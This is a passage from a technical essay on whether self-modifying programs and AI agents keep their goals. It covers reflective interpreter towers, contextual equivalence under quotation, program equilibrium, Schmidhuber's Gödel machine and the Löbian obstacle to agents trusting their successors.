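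A goal written in an agent's memory resembles one of these declarative statements. If editing the sentence "keep the room at 20 degrees" does not change the agent's behaviour, the edit did not change the goal, and protecting the sentence from edits would not preserve the goal either.

### A program that changes what its own text means

Brown and a related language, Blond, let programs work with the interpreter's state. According to Asai (2011), a third language, Black, added the power to change the interpreter itself. Brown and Blond offer the interpreter only as one sealed function, according to Asai, Matsuoka and Yonezawa (1996) in *Duplication and Partial Evaluation*. A program can call that function and add constructs around it, but cannot replace part of it.

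In Black, the interpreter consists of many small functions, which level 1 stores by name. One of them, `base-apply`, contains the rule for applying a function to its arguments. A special instruction, `exec-at-metalevel`, runs an expression one level up, where these names are ordinary variables.

To evaluate the expression `(2 3 4)`, the interpreter first evaluates each item in the list, and numbers evaluate to themselves. It then calls `base-apply` with 2 as the function and the list of 3 and 4 as the arguments. The standard rule checks whether 2 is a built-in or user-defined function. It is neither, so the rule reports "Not a function" and the level terminates.

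Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, takes up an introductory example from Black in which a program changes this rule so that a number in function position multiplies. In Black one could write the change as follows:

```
(exec-at-metalevel
  (let ((old-apply base-apply))
    (set! base-apply
      (lambda (operator operands env cont)
        (if (number? operator)
            (cont (scheme-apply * (cons operator operands)))
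            (old-apply operator operands env cont))))))
```

The code saves the old rule under the name `old-apply` and stores a new one in its place. If the item in function position is a number, the new rule multiplies it by the arguments and hands the product to the continuation. Otherwise it calls the old rule. From then on `(2 3 4)` gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3 because `+` is not a number. (In Amin's own system, such a change must also come with a proof that old programs keep their results.)

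At level 0, the text `(2 3 4)` is the same before and after the change, but its result differs. At level 1, the change was an ordinary assignment of a new value to a variable. Nothing changed at level 2, where the rule governing level 1 expressions resides, so typing `(2 3 4)` at level 1 still produces the error message. Asai and colleagues show the same effect with an interpreter modified to print every expression it evaluates. The printing stops as soon as the user leaves level 0 for level 1.

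This is the same as the thermostat's reversed interpreter, except that the program made the swap itself. Whether the change is self-modification therefore depends on whether the interpreter counts as part of the machine. This kind of power also makes programs hard to reason about. Amin cites Wand's 1998 theorem that, in one such setting, two programs are interchangeable only if they are identical except for their variable names.

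### Whether a program means anything apart from what runs it

Saying that the new rule changed the meaning of `(2 3 4)` is ambiguous, because "meaning" can refer to what an expression stands for or to what happens when a processor works on it. Smith's thesis distinguishes the two using the example of a person who hears "a composer who died in 1750" and answers "J. S. Bach". Processing in the person's head led from the phrase to the name, but the fact that both stand for the same man depends on how words relate to the world.

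Smith designed 3-Lisp so that its processor replaces each expression with a simpler one that stands for the same thing. If x stands for five and y for six, `(+ x y)` becomes the numeral 11. Standard Lisp sometimes returns another name for a thing and sometimes the thing itself. Smith argues that a language can't describe itself coherently until this confusion is removed.

On this view, a program is a structure that a processor works on, and it can stand for something independently of the processor. Smith needs that independence because, without a separate account of what expressions mean, nobody can call a processor correct or incorrect. The processor "is merely what it is". Smith later argued in *Computational Reflections* (Cantwell Smith, 2026) that the standard foundations of computer science deal with mechanism and almost completely ignore meaning.

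This distinction affects whether the thermostat's new interpreter can be called "faulty". That label assumes that "below" keeps its ordinary meaning regardless of what the interpreter does with the word. The observer who reads only the text made the same assumption by reading the heating rule as ordinary English to find the goal. Someone who instead holds that a program means whatever its interpreter makes it do has no grounds for calling the interpreter faulty. They would say the reversed thermostat has a different program-and-interpreter pair with a different target. `(2 3 4)` raises the same question, but few people already have a firm view of what it should mean.

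### The same tower without the floors

Smith already doubted whether the tower and changes to its levels were facts about these languages. The thesis offers two accounts of what happens when a 3-Lisp program reflects. In the first, a single processor shifts from one level to another. In the second, infinitely many processors run at once, each producing the one below. The two accounts are "behaviourally equivalent", and Smith declines to say which is correct. Smith also leaves open whether a process reflects on itself or a different process reflects on it. Answering this would require a rule for when two processes are the same process, and Smith sees no particular reason to choose one rule over another.

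Wand and Friedman turned the single-processor account into mathematics. They objected that existing models either used reflection to explain reflection or were bound up with the details of an implementation. In an ordinary language one can write the interpreter as a function of type

`Exp → Env → K → A`

which takes an expression, an environment and a continuation (K) and yields an answer. For Brown they added one more input:

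`Exp → Env → K → MK → A`

MK is the type of metacontinuations. A metacontinuation represents the state of the interpreter above and, by implication, the rest of the tower. They say it is "not far wrong" to think of it as a list of interpreters. Going up a level and going down a level undo each other. Going up removes the first item from the list and resumes from it, while going down puts the current continuation at the front and starts afresh.

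The endless tower has a finite definition, `T = meta-cons(κ₀, T)`, where κ₀ is the standard starting state of an interpreter and meta-cons puts an item at the front of a list. T is therefore a list whose first item is κ₀ and whose remainder is T itself. A computer can produce its items as needed.

This description leaves out the tower's levels but still predicts everything they were meant to explain. One of Wand and Friedman's examples is a procedure called `jump`, which returns its argument without passing it to the continuation. That would end the computation in a language without a tower, but in Brown it ends level 0, and the value appears at level 1, where the user can keep typing. Another `jump` leads to level 2. The user could not tell from the screen whether Brown was an infinite tower or one interpreter with a list.

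Bas Steunebrink, a researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, built a system called Sleight based on the second picture. He describes it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser. Sleight has one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. Reification takes a state off the stack and runs the interpreter from it, and reflection puts the current state on the stack. Steunebrink calls this a "reflective bungalow". He prefers it to the tower on principle, because if there is always another level of internal state to reify, the rules of the whole machine must be circular or have no foundation.

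The bungalow gives programs great power over themselves. Code running in Sleight can read and change the call stack, every variable and its own source code, with about 50 million opportunities per second to interrupt a process and do so. By default, Sleight stops a process while other code inspects it. If a programmer lets the process continue, a program that examines its own call stack changes the stack by doing so. Steunebrink says that a process can easily cripple itself but cannot crash the interpreter, which stays the same throughout this rewriting. He designed Sleight as a platform for Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine.

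### Where a real tower stops

Every working tower of interpreters has a top. Maes explains that the languages of the 1980s made their towers appear infinite by using a second interpreter, written in another language, that had to behave exactly like the one programs could inspect. Steunebrink calls the top of a practical tower a black box because no program can reify its state. In *Computational reflection*, Maes concludes more generally that a system always has a kernel it cannot make explicit and modifiable, because it can modify itself only so far and still run.

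Asai and colleagues therefore distinguish the interpreter that a user can observe from the one that runs the program. A wide gap between them would break the causal connection. The simplest faithful design creates a new interpreted copy of level 1 as soon as a program accesses that level. Changes to the copy then take effect, but everything runs slowly because one interpreter is running another. A faster design lets programs call the compiled interpreter directly, but a program that replaces part of level 1 then changes only the observable interpreter and leaves the compiled one unchanged.

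Black compromises by compiling its interpreter with hooks, places where the interpreter looks up the current value of a name such as `base-apply` in the level-1 environment. If the user has stored a new rule under that name, the interpreter uses it; otherwise, the compiled rule runs at nearly full speed.

The hooks reach up only one level. Suppose a program changes the level-2 interpreter so that it prints a line whenever it applies a function. In the infinite tower, the level-2 interpreter runs the level-1 interpreter, so lines should appear as level 1 runs the user's program. In Black, no lines appear, because the level-1 functions are compiled code that the level-2 interpreter does not run. Lines do appear for any level-1 function that the user has replaced. If the user has replaced none, the program has changed its interpreter's interpreter, and can confirm this by looking up the new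 definition, but its own execution continues exactly as before.

*Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2018) shows how to turn a tower of interpreters, each running the one above it, into a compiler. An example of a tower is a Python program running on an x86 processor that a JavaScript program emulates on an ARM chip. The compiler translates the top program into code for the bottom machine in one pass, without the intermediate interpretation. The method relies on interpreters that can either carry out an instruction or emit code for it. Only the interpreter nearest the user's program emits code of its own, and the others pass its output down.

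They first do this for Pink, a small Lisp-like language, with any number of interpreters stacked on one another. If one of these interpreters is modified to count how often a program uses its variables, the compiled code includes the counting instructions. They then extend the method to Purple, a variant of Black with a conceptually infinite tower of interpreters, in which a program can change the rules and recompile its functions under the new ones.

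Compilation moves the change from the interpreter into the compiled program. In Black, a new application rule alters the interpreter and leaves the user's text alone. Compiling `(2 3 4)` under the new rule produces code that multiplies, which differs from the code the old rule would have produced. The same chip runs either version. An engineer would therefore find a change to the expression by comparing the compiled files, but not by comparing the source files.

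### One run, two true reports

The run in which a Black program replaces its application rule and then prints 24 can be described in two ways. At the level of the tower of interpreters, the program rewrote its own interpreter. At the level of the implementation, which Asai and colleagues wrote in the Lisp dialect Scheme, one fixed interpreter took the level-1 environment from its stack, changed one entry, put the environment back and continued. Both descriptions are true, but they differ in whether the level-1 rules are part of the machine, as in the first, or data, as in the second.

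The Scheme program exists and the infinite tower does not, but this does not settle whether only the second report is true. Someone who wants to know which changes will take effect does have to consult the implementation, as the silent change at level 2 shows. But the Scheme program also needs something to run it, so a person who accepts only what exists at the bottom will have to describe the run in terms of the chip, where there are no application rules to change. Asai and colleagues also use the tower as the standard for what Black programs ought to do, and they call the implementation an approximation when it departs from the tower.

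Suppose the thermostat's heating rule is a Black program containing `(< temperature 20)`, and another line of the program replaces `base-apply` so that a call to `<` computes `>`. The thermostat begins to heat rooms that are already warm. Guarantees that the heating rule and the Scheme interpreter will never change both still hold. Neither rules out the failure, because the change took place in the level-1 environment, which is outside the heating rule and is data to the Scheme interpreter.

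Everitt and colleagues' model covers this thermostat only if each policy's name includes the level-1 environment as well as the text of the heating rule. The engineer then has to treat every write to that environment as choosing a new policy.

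## When do two versions of a program count as the same?

An engineer who treats every write to the level-1 environment as the choice of a new policy will have a long list of new policies, most of them harmless. To find the harmful ones, the engineer needs a standard for when a new version counts as the same as the old one. Anyone who says that a rewrite kept the goal is already using such a standard, because they have decided that what the rewrite changed didn't matter.

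Kavvos's scale of program equalities has three standards: the same text, the same behaviour using the same computing resources, and the same behaviour regardless of resources. Suppose a chess program rewrites itself. If it only renames a variable, the two versions are the same by all three standards, because Kavvos's test of identical text allows consistent renaming, unlike a plain comparison of files. If it adopts a slower search that finds the same moves, the versions are the same only by the third standard. The slower search wouldn't matter in a friendly game, but it could make the program lose in a tournament with a clock.

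The right standard therefore depends on what the program's surroundings can detect. People who study programming languages have a definition that makes this exact.

### What a surrounding program can detect

A context is a program with a hole in it, written `C[·]`. Putting a fragment T into the hole gives the complete program `C[T]`. *Explicit evaluation* (2013), a blog post by the computer scientist John Shutt, defines contextual equivalence in roughly these terms:

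`T₁ ≅ T₂` if and only if, for every context C and every observable result V, `C[T₁]` produces V exactly when `C[T₂]` does.

A compiler can replace a program fragment with a contextually equivalent one anywhere without changing any result (Shutt, 2015). An agent could safely do the same with its own subroutines.

The definition leaves open which results are observable. For the pure lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every program is a function, the course notes *More about equality (graduate only)* treat whether a program halts as the only observable result. This is enough to distinguish fragments that return different numbers. If one fragment returns 3 and another returns 4, some context halts on 3 and loops forever on 4, so the fragments are not equivalent.

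In the lambda calculus, `λx.T` is the function that takes an input x and returns T. The notes compare two ways of writing the number one, which this language represents as the instruction to apply s once to z:

```
λs.λz. s z
λs.λz. s ((λs.λz.z) s z)
```

The inner part of the longer version, `(λs.λz.z) s z`, returns z. A run normally stops when it reaches a function, without simplifying the function's body, so running the longer version never turns it into the shorter one. Even so, the two versions behave the same in every context.

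Contexts can distinguish more programs in a richer language. Kavvos discusses the problem of measuring how much of its input a function examines. Take `F(f) = f(0)` and `G(f) = f(0) + f(5) − f(5)`. If f always returns a number and does nothing else, F and G give the same answer. But if functions can keep records, a context can supply an f that logs every call, and the log will show that G calls `f(5)`. Suppose f is a database of medical records. Two versions of an agent might reach the same decision about every patient, while a log shows that only one of them opens a neighbour's file. Whether the two behave alike depends on whether reading a file counts as behaviour.

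### An operator that hands over the text

A program in the pure lambda calculus cannot recover the text of a value that it receives. Kavvos gives a short proof due to Henk Barendregt. Let I be the identity function `λx.x`, which returns its input unchanged. Applying I to itself, written `I I`, gives I. Write `⌜M⌝` for data that represent the text of M, and suppose that some term Q turned every M into `⌜M⌝`. Since `I I` equals I, we would have

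`⌜I⌝ = Q I = Q (I I) = ⌜I I⌝`

But `⌜I⌝` and `⌜I I⌝` represent different texts, and the calculus never equates two different finished results, so Q does not exist. In 1936 Stephen Kleene showed that a single term can do the reverse, turning `⌜M⌝` back into M for every M without free variables.

A language designer can still add the missing operator by hand. In 1998 Mitchell Wand, who had earlier designed the reflective language Brown with Daniel Friedman, worked out what happens to the lambda calculus after such an addition. Wand's operator is called `fexpr`, after an old Lisp device that *Fexpr* (2011) describes as a procedure that acts on the syntax of its operands and not on their values. The extended calculus has three rules:

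```
((λx.T) V)     →  T, with V in place of x
((fexpr V) T)  →  (V encode(T))
(eval T)       →  decode(T)
```

Here V is a value, a term that has finished running. `fexpr V` takes its argument T before T has run, as Brown's `quote` does. It then translates the text of T into data and passes the data to V. The operator `eval` turns such data back into a program.

The translation must produce data that a program can examine but that will not start running. Mogensen explains in *Efficient self-interpretation in lambda calculus* that programmers usually represent data in the lambda calculus by terms that allow no further steps. Wand used an encoding of this kind, which represents each piece of code as a function that expects three procedures, one for each kind of term. The code of a variable calls the first procedure, the code of an application such as `I I` calls the second, and the code of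 a function such as `λx.x` calls the third. Each call passes on the parts of the term, so a program can work down through the whole text.

Wand proved that two terms of this language are contextually equivalent if and only if they are identical up to the renaming of variables. One direction is unsurprising, since terms that differ only in the names of their variables run alike and have codes that differ only in names. For the other direction, suppose two terms differ by more than names. Comparing their codes from the top down, we reach a place where they diverge, for example because one has an application where the other has a function. We can write a procedure that goes to that place, halts if it finds what the first term has there, and loops forever otherwise. Passing that procedure to `fexpr` gives a context that separates the terms.

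For I and `I I`, the place is at the very top. Let `halt` stand for any procedure that accepts what it receives and stops, and `loop` for one that accepts what it receives and then runs forever. The separating context is

```
((fexpr (λc. c halt loop halt)) [·])
```

When the hole contains `I`, c is the code of a function, so it calls the third procedure and the program halts. When the hole contains `I I`, c is the code of an application, so it calls the second procedure and the program never halts. Replacing `I I` with `I` was safe in the original calculus, but even this simplification is unsafe in the extended one, because a program's behavior might depend on the difference.

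*Explicit evaluation* reduces the proof to its core. If some context turns every term into an observable result, and different terms always give different results, then two terms are contextually equivalent only if their text is identical. The encoding affects only how easily a program can inspect what it receives.

### Marking what to run

Kavvos calls the theorem "the last nail in the coffin" and concludes that functional languages able to define quoting internally cannot be studied semantically. If every difference in text is a difference in meaning, a theory of meaning adds nothing to a comparison of texts. Kavvos also presents the theorem as the end of research on Smith's reflective towers.

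Shutt (2010) accepts the theorem but rejects this conclusion. *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application* presents Kernel, a Lisp dialect built around fexprs, and a family of "vau calculi" for reasoning about them. One chapter is titled "The theory of fexprs is (and isn't) trivial".

The argument turns on how a calculus distinguishes a term that should run from one that should stay as data. Wand's calculus runs every term unless a surrounding operator prevents it, which Shutt calls implicit evaluation. A vau calculus does the opposite. It leaves source text alone until the text appears directly inside a marker that says "evaluate this", which Shutt calls explicit evaluation. The main rules for the marker are:

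```
[eval S e]          →  S
[eval s e]          →  the value of the name s in e
[eval (T₁ . T₂) e]  →  [combine [eval T₁ e] T₂ e]
```

S is a constant such as a number, s is a name, and e is an environment. `(T₁ . T₂)` is a list with T₁ at its head and T₂ as the rest. The `combine` marker applies a procedure to unevaluated arguments. An ordinary procedure has a wrapper that causes its arguments to be evaluated. A fexpr has no wrapper, so it receives its arguments as text.

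As text, the source expression `(* 6 7)` is a list of three items, and it is not interchangeable with 42 because a fexpr can count the items. But if e gives `*` its usual meaning, the rules turn the term `[eval (* 6 7) e]` into 42 wherever it occurs, and no surrounding context can prevent this or inspect the term first. As *Fexpr* points out, a fexpr that receives the operand 42 cannot determine whether someone wrote 42 in the source or a program multiplied 6 by 7.

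Such a calculus can express the claim that two texts do the same thing when run: for all environments e, `[eval T₁ e] ≅ [eval T₂ e]`. This may be true even when the texts are easy to tell apart. An engineer would want to check this claim for the reworded thermostat.

Shutt's talk adds that the version of vau calculus without environments is a conservative extension of the lambda calculus, so every lambda term reduces as before. However, chains of reasoning are longer. In the talk's example, a function squares the sum of 2 and 3. Getting to 25 takes three steps in the lambda calculus but twenty in the vau calculus, which also describes how the source text is read and evaluated.

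Shutt grants that Wand's relation remains trivial. Let e₀ be a standard environment, and call two source expressions T₁ and T₂ alike if `[eval C[T₁] e₀] ≅ [eval C[T₂] e₀]` for every context C. The hole in C is now inside the text that `eval` will evaluate, so C can include a fexpr that inspects whatever fills the hole, and two source expressions are therefore alike only if they are identical.

Even in ordinary Lisp, whether two programs count as the same can depend on whether one compares them before or after preprocessing. DAY (2012), in *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme*, repeats Albert Meyer's remark that Lisp's `quote` seems safe because it acts when the system parses the text, not when the program runs. According to *Explicit evaluation*, a preprocessor can therefore remove `quote` before the program runs by replacing `(quote (+ 1 2))` with instructions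 that build the list from its separate symbols. Contexts in the preprocessed language contain no general quotation, so the collapse does not occur. But a context in the original text can still put its hole inside a quotation and expose any difference in wording.

Kavvos's verdict is too sweeping, because one can prove that differently written programs give interchangeable results in a language with fexprs. Such proofs are a large part of what a semantic study is for. But a vau calculus supports them only for terms already committed to evaluation. If an agent's source file may end up as the argument of someone else's fexpr, Wand's theorem applies to it.

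### Giving code its own type

Kavvos's own way past the theorem is to use types, labels that limit how a program may combine its parts. If A is a type of values, such as numbers, then `□A` (read "box A") is the type of code that produces such values. Three operations are then harmless:

```
E    : □A → A                 runs a piece of code
app  : □(A → B) → □A → □B     joins a function's code to its input's code
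gnum : □A → □□A               turns code into code for that code
```

There is no general operation of type `A → □A`. Such an operation would recover a text from a value, which is what the impossible term Q was supposed to do. If we read the box as "necessarily", the types of the three permitted operations match standard axioms of modal logic, the logic of necessity. That logic lets us infer that a statement is true if it is necessary, but not the converse.

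Rowan Davies and Frank Pfenning had already designed a lambda calculus with this structure. It separates variables that stand for code from variables that stand for values. A boxed term may mention only code variables, because a program may hold a value without having an expression for it. Kavvos adds operations that inspect boxed code and proves that the resulting calculus is consistent.

A function can now distinguish I from `I I` only if it receives them boxed, as `box I` or `box (I I)`, and in that case its type shows that it might do so. Wand's theorem still holds, because a context that puts its hole inside a box can still inspect the text. But an engineer can use the types to see where to be careful. Rewording a subroutine is safe if the subroutine only ever passes on its results as values, but if its text ends up in a box, any edit could matter.

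Other languages draw the same boundary for practical reasons. *Reflective functional language for hardware design and theorem proving* presents reFLect, a strongly typed language in which programs can build expressions and take them apart. MetaML, a language for programs that run in several stages, treats code for a later stage as a separate kind of value. In *A Sound Reduction Semantics for untyped CBN Multi-Stage Computation*, Taha gives rules for simplifying later-stage code before it runs. These rules are safe only if nothing can inspect that code, because otherwise a program could detect that `I I` had become `I`. Taha chose the subtitle "the Theory of MetaML is Non-trivial" in answer to Wand's description of fexprs.

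Even when no program can inspect code, storing a program is different from running it. *Reasoning about multi-stage programs* gives the example of a program that never terminates. It does no harm while it is stored as code, but once it runs, the computation around it never finishes. Similarly, an agent that keeps the text of a destructive plan in memory differs from one that carries the plan out.

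### When other agents read the code

An agent may encounter other agents that can read its program. If it does, rewriting the program can change what happens to the agent even when its behaviour stays the same. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a model for calculating this effect.

The model starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. Each player in a game submits a program, which may read the other players' programs and chooses a move for its player. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs.

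Suppose that Ann and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In the ordinary game defection pays more whatever the other player does, so both defect. Now let both submit Tennenholtz's program:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
ELSE defect
```

The two program files, P1 and P2, match, so both players cooperate and get 3. If Ann submits anything else, the files differ and Bob's program defects, so Ann gets at most 1. The same applies to Bob, so neither player gains by deviating.

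Next, Ann's program, whose original text is p, rewrites itself before the game, and Bob's stays the same. An equivalent rewrite can take two forms.

In one case, Ann's new program contains a stored copy of p and cooperates if Bob's file matches it. Bob's file is still p, so Ann cooperates. Bob's program compares the two files, finds a difference and defects. Ann's payoff falls from 3 to 0.

In the other case, such as when Ann changes `P1 = P2` to `P2 = P1`, the new program compares Bob's file with its own current text. The files no longer match, so both programs defect, and Ann's payoff falls from 3 to 1.

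| Ann's program | Ann's move | Bob's move | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Rewrite that compares with the old text | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Rewrite that compares with its own new text | Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

Both rewrites preserve behaviour, but at different levels of description. If we treat Ann's program as a function of Bob's file alone, only the version with the stored copy is equivalent to the original, because both cooperate only with p. If we treat it as a function of both files, only the version with `P2 = P1` is equivalent, because equality is symmetric and so the new line always gives the same answer as the old one. Before the rewrite, nobody could have learned from Ann's moves whether the program's rule was to cooperate with the text p or with copies of itself, because its own text was p.

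The difference shows again if Bob's program makes the same change as Ann's. Two programs that both look for the old text will both fail to find it, and each player gets 1. Two programs that both compare the current files will find that they match, and each player gets 3. (The programs here can read their own files because the computer supplies them. Kleene's second recursion theorem lets a program obtain its own text without such help, and Kavvos shows that its type has the form of Löb's theorem about provability.)

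Like a context with a fexpr, Bob's program takes the text of Ann's program and responds to its wording. It is stricter than anything in Wand's calculus because it compares the files character by character and would defect even if the only difference were a variable's name.

Text comparison can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can give players any payoffs that some choice of strategies produces, provided each player gets at least the amount the others cannot prevent them from getting. In this game, that minimum is 1. For example, the players could submit a program under which Ann always cooperates and Bob cooperates half the time. Ann then expects 1.5 and Bob expects 4, and either player would expect 1 or less after changing the text. The loss from a harmless rewording depends on the arrangement that the text comparison enforced,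 which may have little to do with the agent's goal.

One contributor to an online discussion of stable preferences called it "almost a theorem" that, under several provisos, an agent which maximises expected utility is stable under self-modification. One proviso was that other agents care only about the agent's decisions, not its internal structure. Ann's case shows why this proviso is necessary. The proviso plays the same role as the assumption of modification independence in the theorems of Everitt and colleagues. That assumption fails here because Bob's move is a percept and depends on which text Ann's program adopts.

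An agent that foresaw this would be reluctant to edit itself. Under the version with `P2 = P1`, an edit to Ann's program would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 2 units of payoff in each game, perhaps by making the program run faster. The same rule can also give an agent a reason to edit itself. An agent whose program differs from Bob's gets at most 1, but could get 3 by turning itself into an exact copy of Bob's program. If it cares only about this game, the change serves its present goal, even though the copy's text need not mention that goal.

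Bob has some reason to be more tolerant, since his payoff also falls from 3 to 1 when Ann's program makes the `P2 = P1` edit. But a tolerant program would have to determine whether another program behaves acceptably, and no procedure can decide this for all programs. Bob's program could instead require a proof, as Amin's system does before it accepts a change to the interpreter. Ann's program would then have to prove that its own successor behaves acceptably.

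## Can an agent prove that its rewritten self keeps its goals?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after finding a proof much like the one Bob might ask of Ann. Schmidhuber also proves that any rewrite it makes is the best one available to it. If any design can guarantee that goals survive self-modification, this one should.

### A program that waits for a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber describes a computer that stores everything in one string of bits, s. At each clock tick, a fixed function F computes the next state of s from the current states of s and the environment. One part of s, called p, holds the software, which initially includes a solver and a proof searcher. The solver can be any ordinary method of earning rewards, such as Q-learning. The searcher looks for a program called switchprog that would rewrite p, together with a proof that running it is worthwhile.

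The proofs start from axioms stored in p:

| Axioms | What they cover |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes s |
| Rewards and costs | For example, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits read "11" |
| Environment | Which probability distributions might govern the inputs |
| Initial state | The contents of s at the start, including p |
| Utility | What the machine should maximise, typically the expected sum of its rewards until the end of its life |
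| Mathematics | The usual rules for numbers, probabilities and strings |

The searcher is trying to prove a "target theorem" of this form:

`u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0]`

Here u is the utility function, t₁ is a moment in the near future, and switchbit determines whether switchprog runs. Utility also depends on the state of the environment at t₁. When the last line of a proof has this form, the instruction `check()` checks that enough time remains before t₁. If so, it sets switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ to pass and hands control to switchprog. No other instruction can set switchbit.

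Suppose a machine has a million cycles left and its solver earns 1 point per thousand cycles. The searcher finds a switchprog that takes 10,000 cycles to run, doubles the solver's rate and deletes the searcher. Running it would earn 1,980 points in the remaining 990,000 cycles, compared with 1,000 points if the machine never changed. But if the machine doesn't run it, the searcher keeps searching. Suppose it would find another switchprog 1,000 cycles later that also takes 10,000 cycles to run but triples the original rate. Waiting would then earn `1 + 989 × 3`, or 2,968 points. The target theorem for the first switchprog is therefore false, and a machine whose axioms are true will not prove it.

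Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem states that if the utility function can be formalised and the axioms are consistent, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. As in the example, this is because the "0" side of the inequality already includes everything the searcher might find later.

Consistency is too weak an assumption for this conclusion, because consistent axioms can still describe the machine incorrectly. If the hardware axioms leave out a fault that occasionally flips a bit, the searcher may produce a valid proof that doesn't hold for the actual machine. The theorem also covers only the rewrites that the machine makes. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it will never prove a target theorem.

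### What the machine may change

Once switchprog has control, it may rewrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms, the utility function and everything else in s except the parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input. Schmidhuber says in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* that the optimality theorem depends on there being "no unmodifiable software at all". This claim is about software. F remains outside the software, as Hibbard observed, and the axioms take it as given.

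Schmidhuber also argues that the machine could not install a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards, because it would first have to prove that the change was useful according to its present function. Omohundro makes the same argument about agents that judge changes by expected utility instead of proof.

Even so, the machine may not keep the formula for its utility function. Suppose it is near the end of its life and can prove that further search won't increase its utility. It may then delete the searcher, the axioms and the formula, and give the freed cycles to the solver. The program no longer contains its stated goal, but the deletion was the best available move by the original formula. The machine acts to keep the future scoring well by its present formula, and it keeps the text of that formula only while the text helps it do so.

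The proof for the first rewrite must also cover the later ones. If switchprog installs a searcher with a different utility function, the original machine must account for whatever the new searcher does later. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the "meta-levels" into one. This requirement addresses the worry that a good first rewrite might lead to a disastrous second one, but it makes the first proof much harder to find.

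### Trying to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber treated building a real Gödel machine as a problem about interpreters. Their 2012 chapter in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* covers the theory of self-reflective systems, nested meta-circular evaluators and a working self-reflective system, and then discusses the results. "The Gödel machine" refers to a family of machines, because different ways of implementing the proof search give different machines.

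In the interview with Muehlhauser, Steunebrink considered one part of the problem solved, since programs on his Sleight system could already inspect and change themselves. He was still working on describing Sleight's own rules inside a program that Sleight runs. A Gödel machine needs this description for its hardware axioms. Steunebrink added a Scheduler that divides time between the solver and the searcher, and made its code rewritable too.

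He also pointed out that automated reasoning methods usually assume that the data don't change during the reasoning. In a Gödel machine, the data include the running prover. Schmidhuber's design has an instruction, `state2theorem`, that turns the current contents of part of s into a timestamped theorem. It must not do this when reading the bits would change them. For example, the instruction pointer, which records where the computer is in its program, changes many times while any routine tries to read it.

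Steunebrink mentioned Löb's theorem as one of the remaining hurdles. It limits what a prover can prove about provers like itself. Faster computers and better proof search don't remove that limit, because it concerns which proofs exist.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains ordinary arithmetic, and write `□P` for the arithmetical statement that T proves P. One might expect T to prove `□P → P` for every P, meaning that whatever T proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, it can do so only where the assurance is useless:

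If T proves `□P → P`, then T proves P.

A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves `□P → P` but not P. Then adding "not P" to T gives a consistent system. The new system proves "not `□P`", because it contains both "not P" and `□P → P`. This statement means that T doesn't prove P, which is equivalent to the new system being consistent. So the new system proves its own consistency, which is impossible.

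For example, P could be "0 = 1". A consistent T doesn't prove that 0 = 1, so it can't prove even this limited claim about its own reliability: "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1".

### A parent that reasons like its child

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) treats self-modification as building a successor. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that make decisions the way it does, and they approve similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this setting as a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true.

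In the simplest model, an agent has a goal G and takes an action b only if T proves `b → G`, that is, that taking b leads to G. Let b be the act of building a successor that follows the same rule. The parent reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take an action c only if `□(c → G)`.
2. The parent has to show that, whatever c the successor takes, G follows.
3. Step 1 would give this if T proved `□(c → G) → (c → G)`.
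4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that only if T already proves `c → G`.

So the parent can approve the successor by this route only if it has already checked each action the successor might take. That defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, which is supposed to find actions its parent hasn't thought of. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. Even if the successor is safe and has the same goal, axioms and rule as its parent, the parent can't conclude that the successor will act well because it acts only on proofs.

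Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents do not face this obstacle. Their value function gives the exact expected value of following any named policy, so they don't need to trust any agent's reasoning. A machine that has to use proofs to predict what its successor will do has no such function.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, have argued that the obstacle applies to Gödel machines. Suppose a machine G₁ will by default become G₂, which has the same proof searcher, but could instead become G₂′, which has a slightly different one. To choose G₂′, G₁ must prove that it will earn at least as much reward as G₂. The natural argument is that G₂′ will rewrite itself only after proving the rewrite useful, but this argument works only if the theorems that G₂′ proves are true.

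Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The obstacle makes the example less easy than it looks. The faster searcher would find the same proofs sooner and so make the same rewrites sooner, which is an advantage only if those rewrites are good. A change that leaves all later behaviour and timing exactly as they were needs no such trust, because both sides of the comparison are then equal whatever the searcher goes on to prove. But it brings no gain, and Schmidhuber's target theorem demands one. (He also gives a relaxed version with "≥" that would let it through.)

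None of this contradicts the optimality theorem, which would also hold for a machine that never found a single proof.

### Trust that runs down

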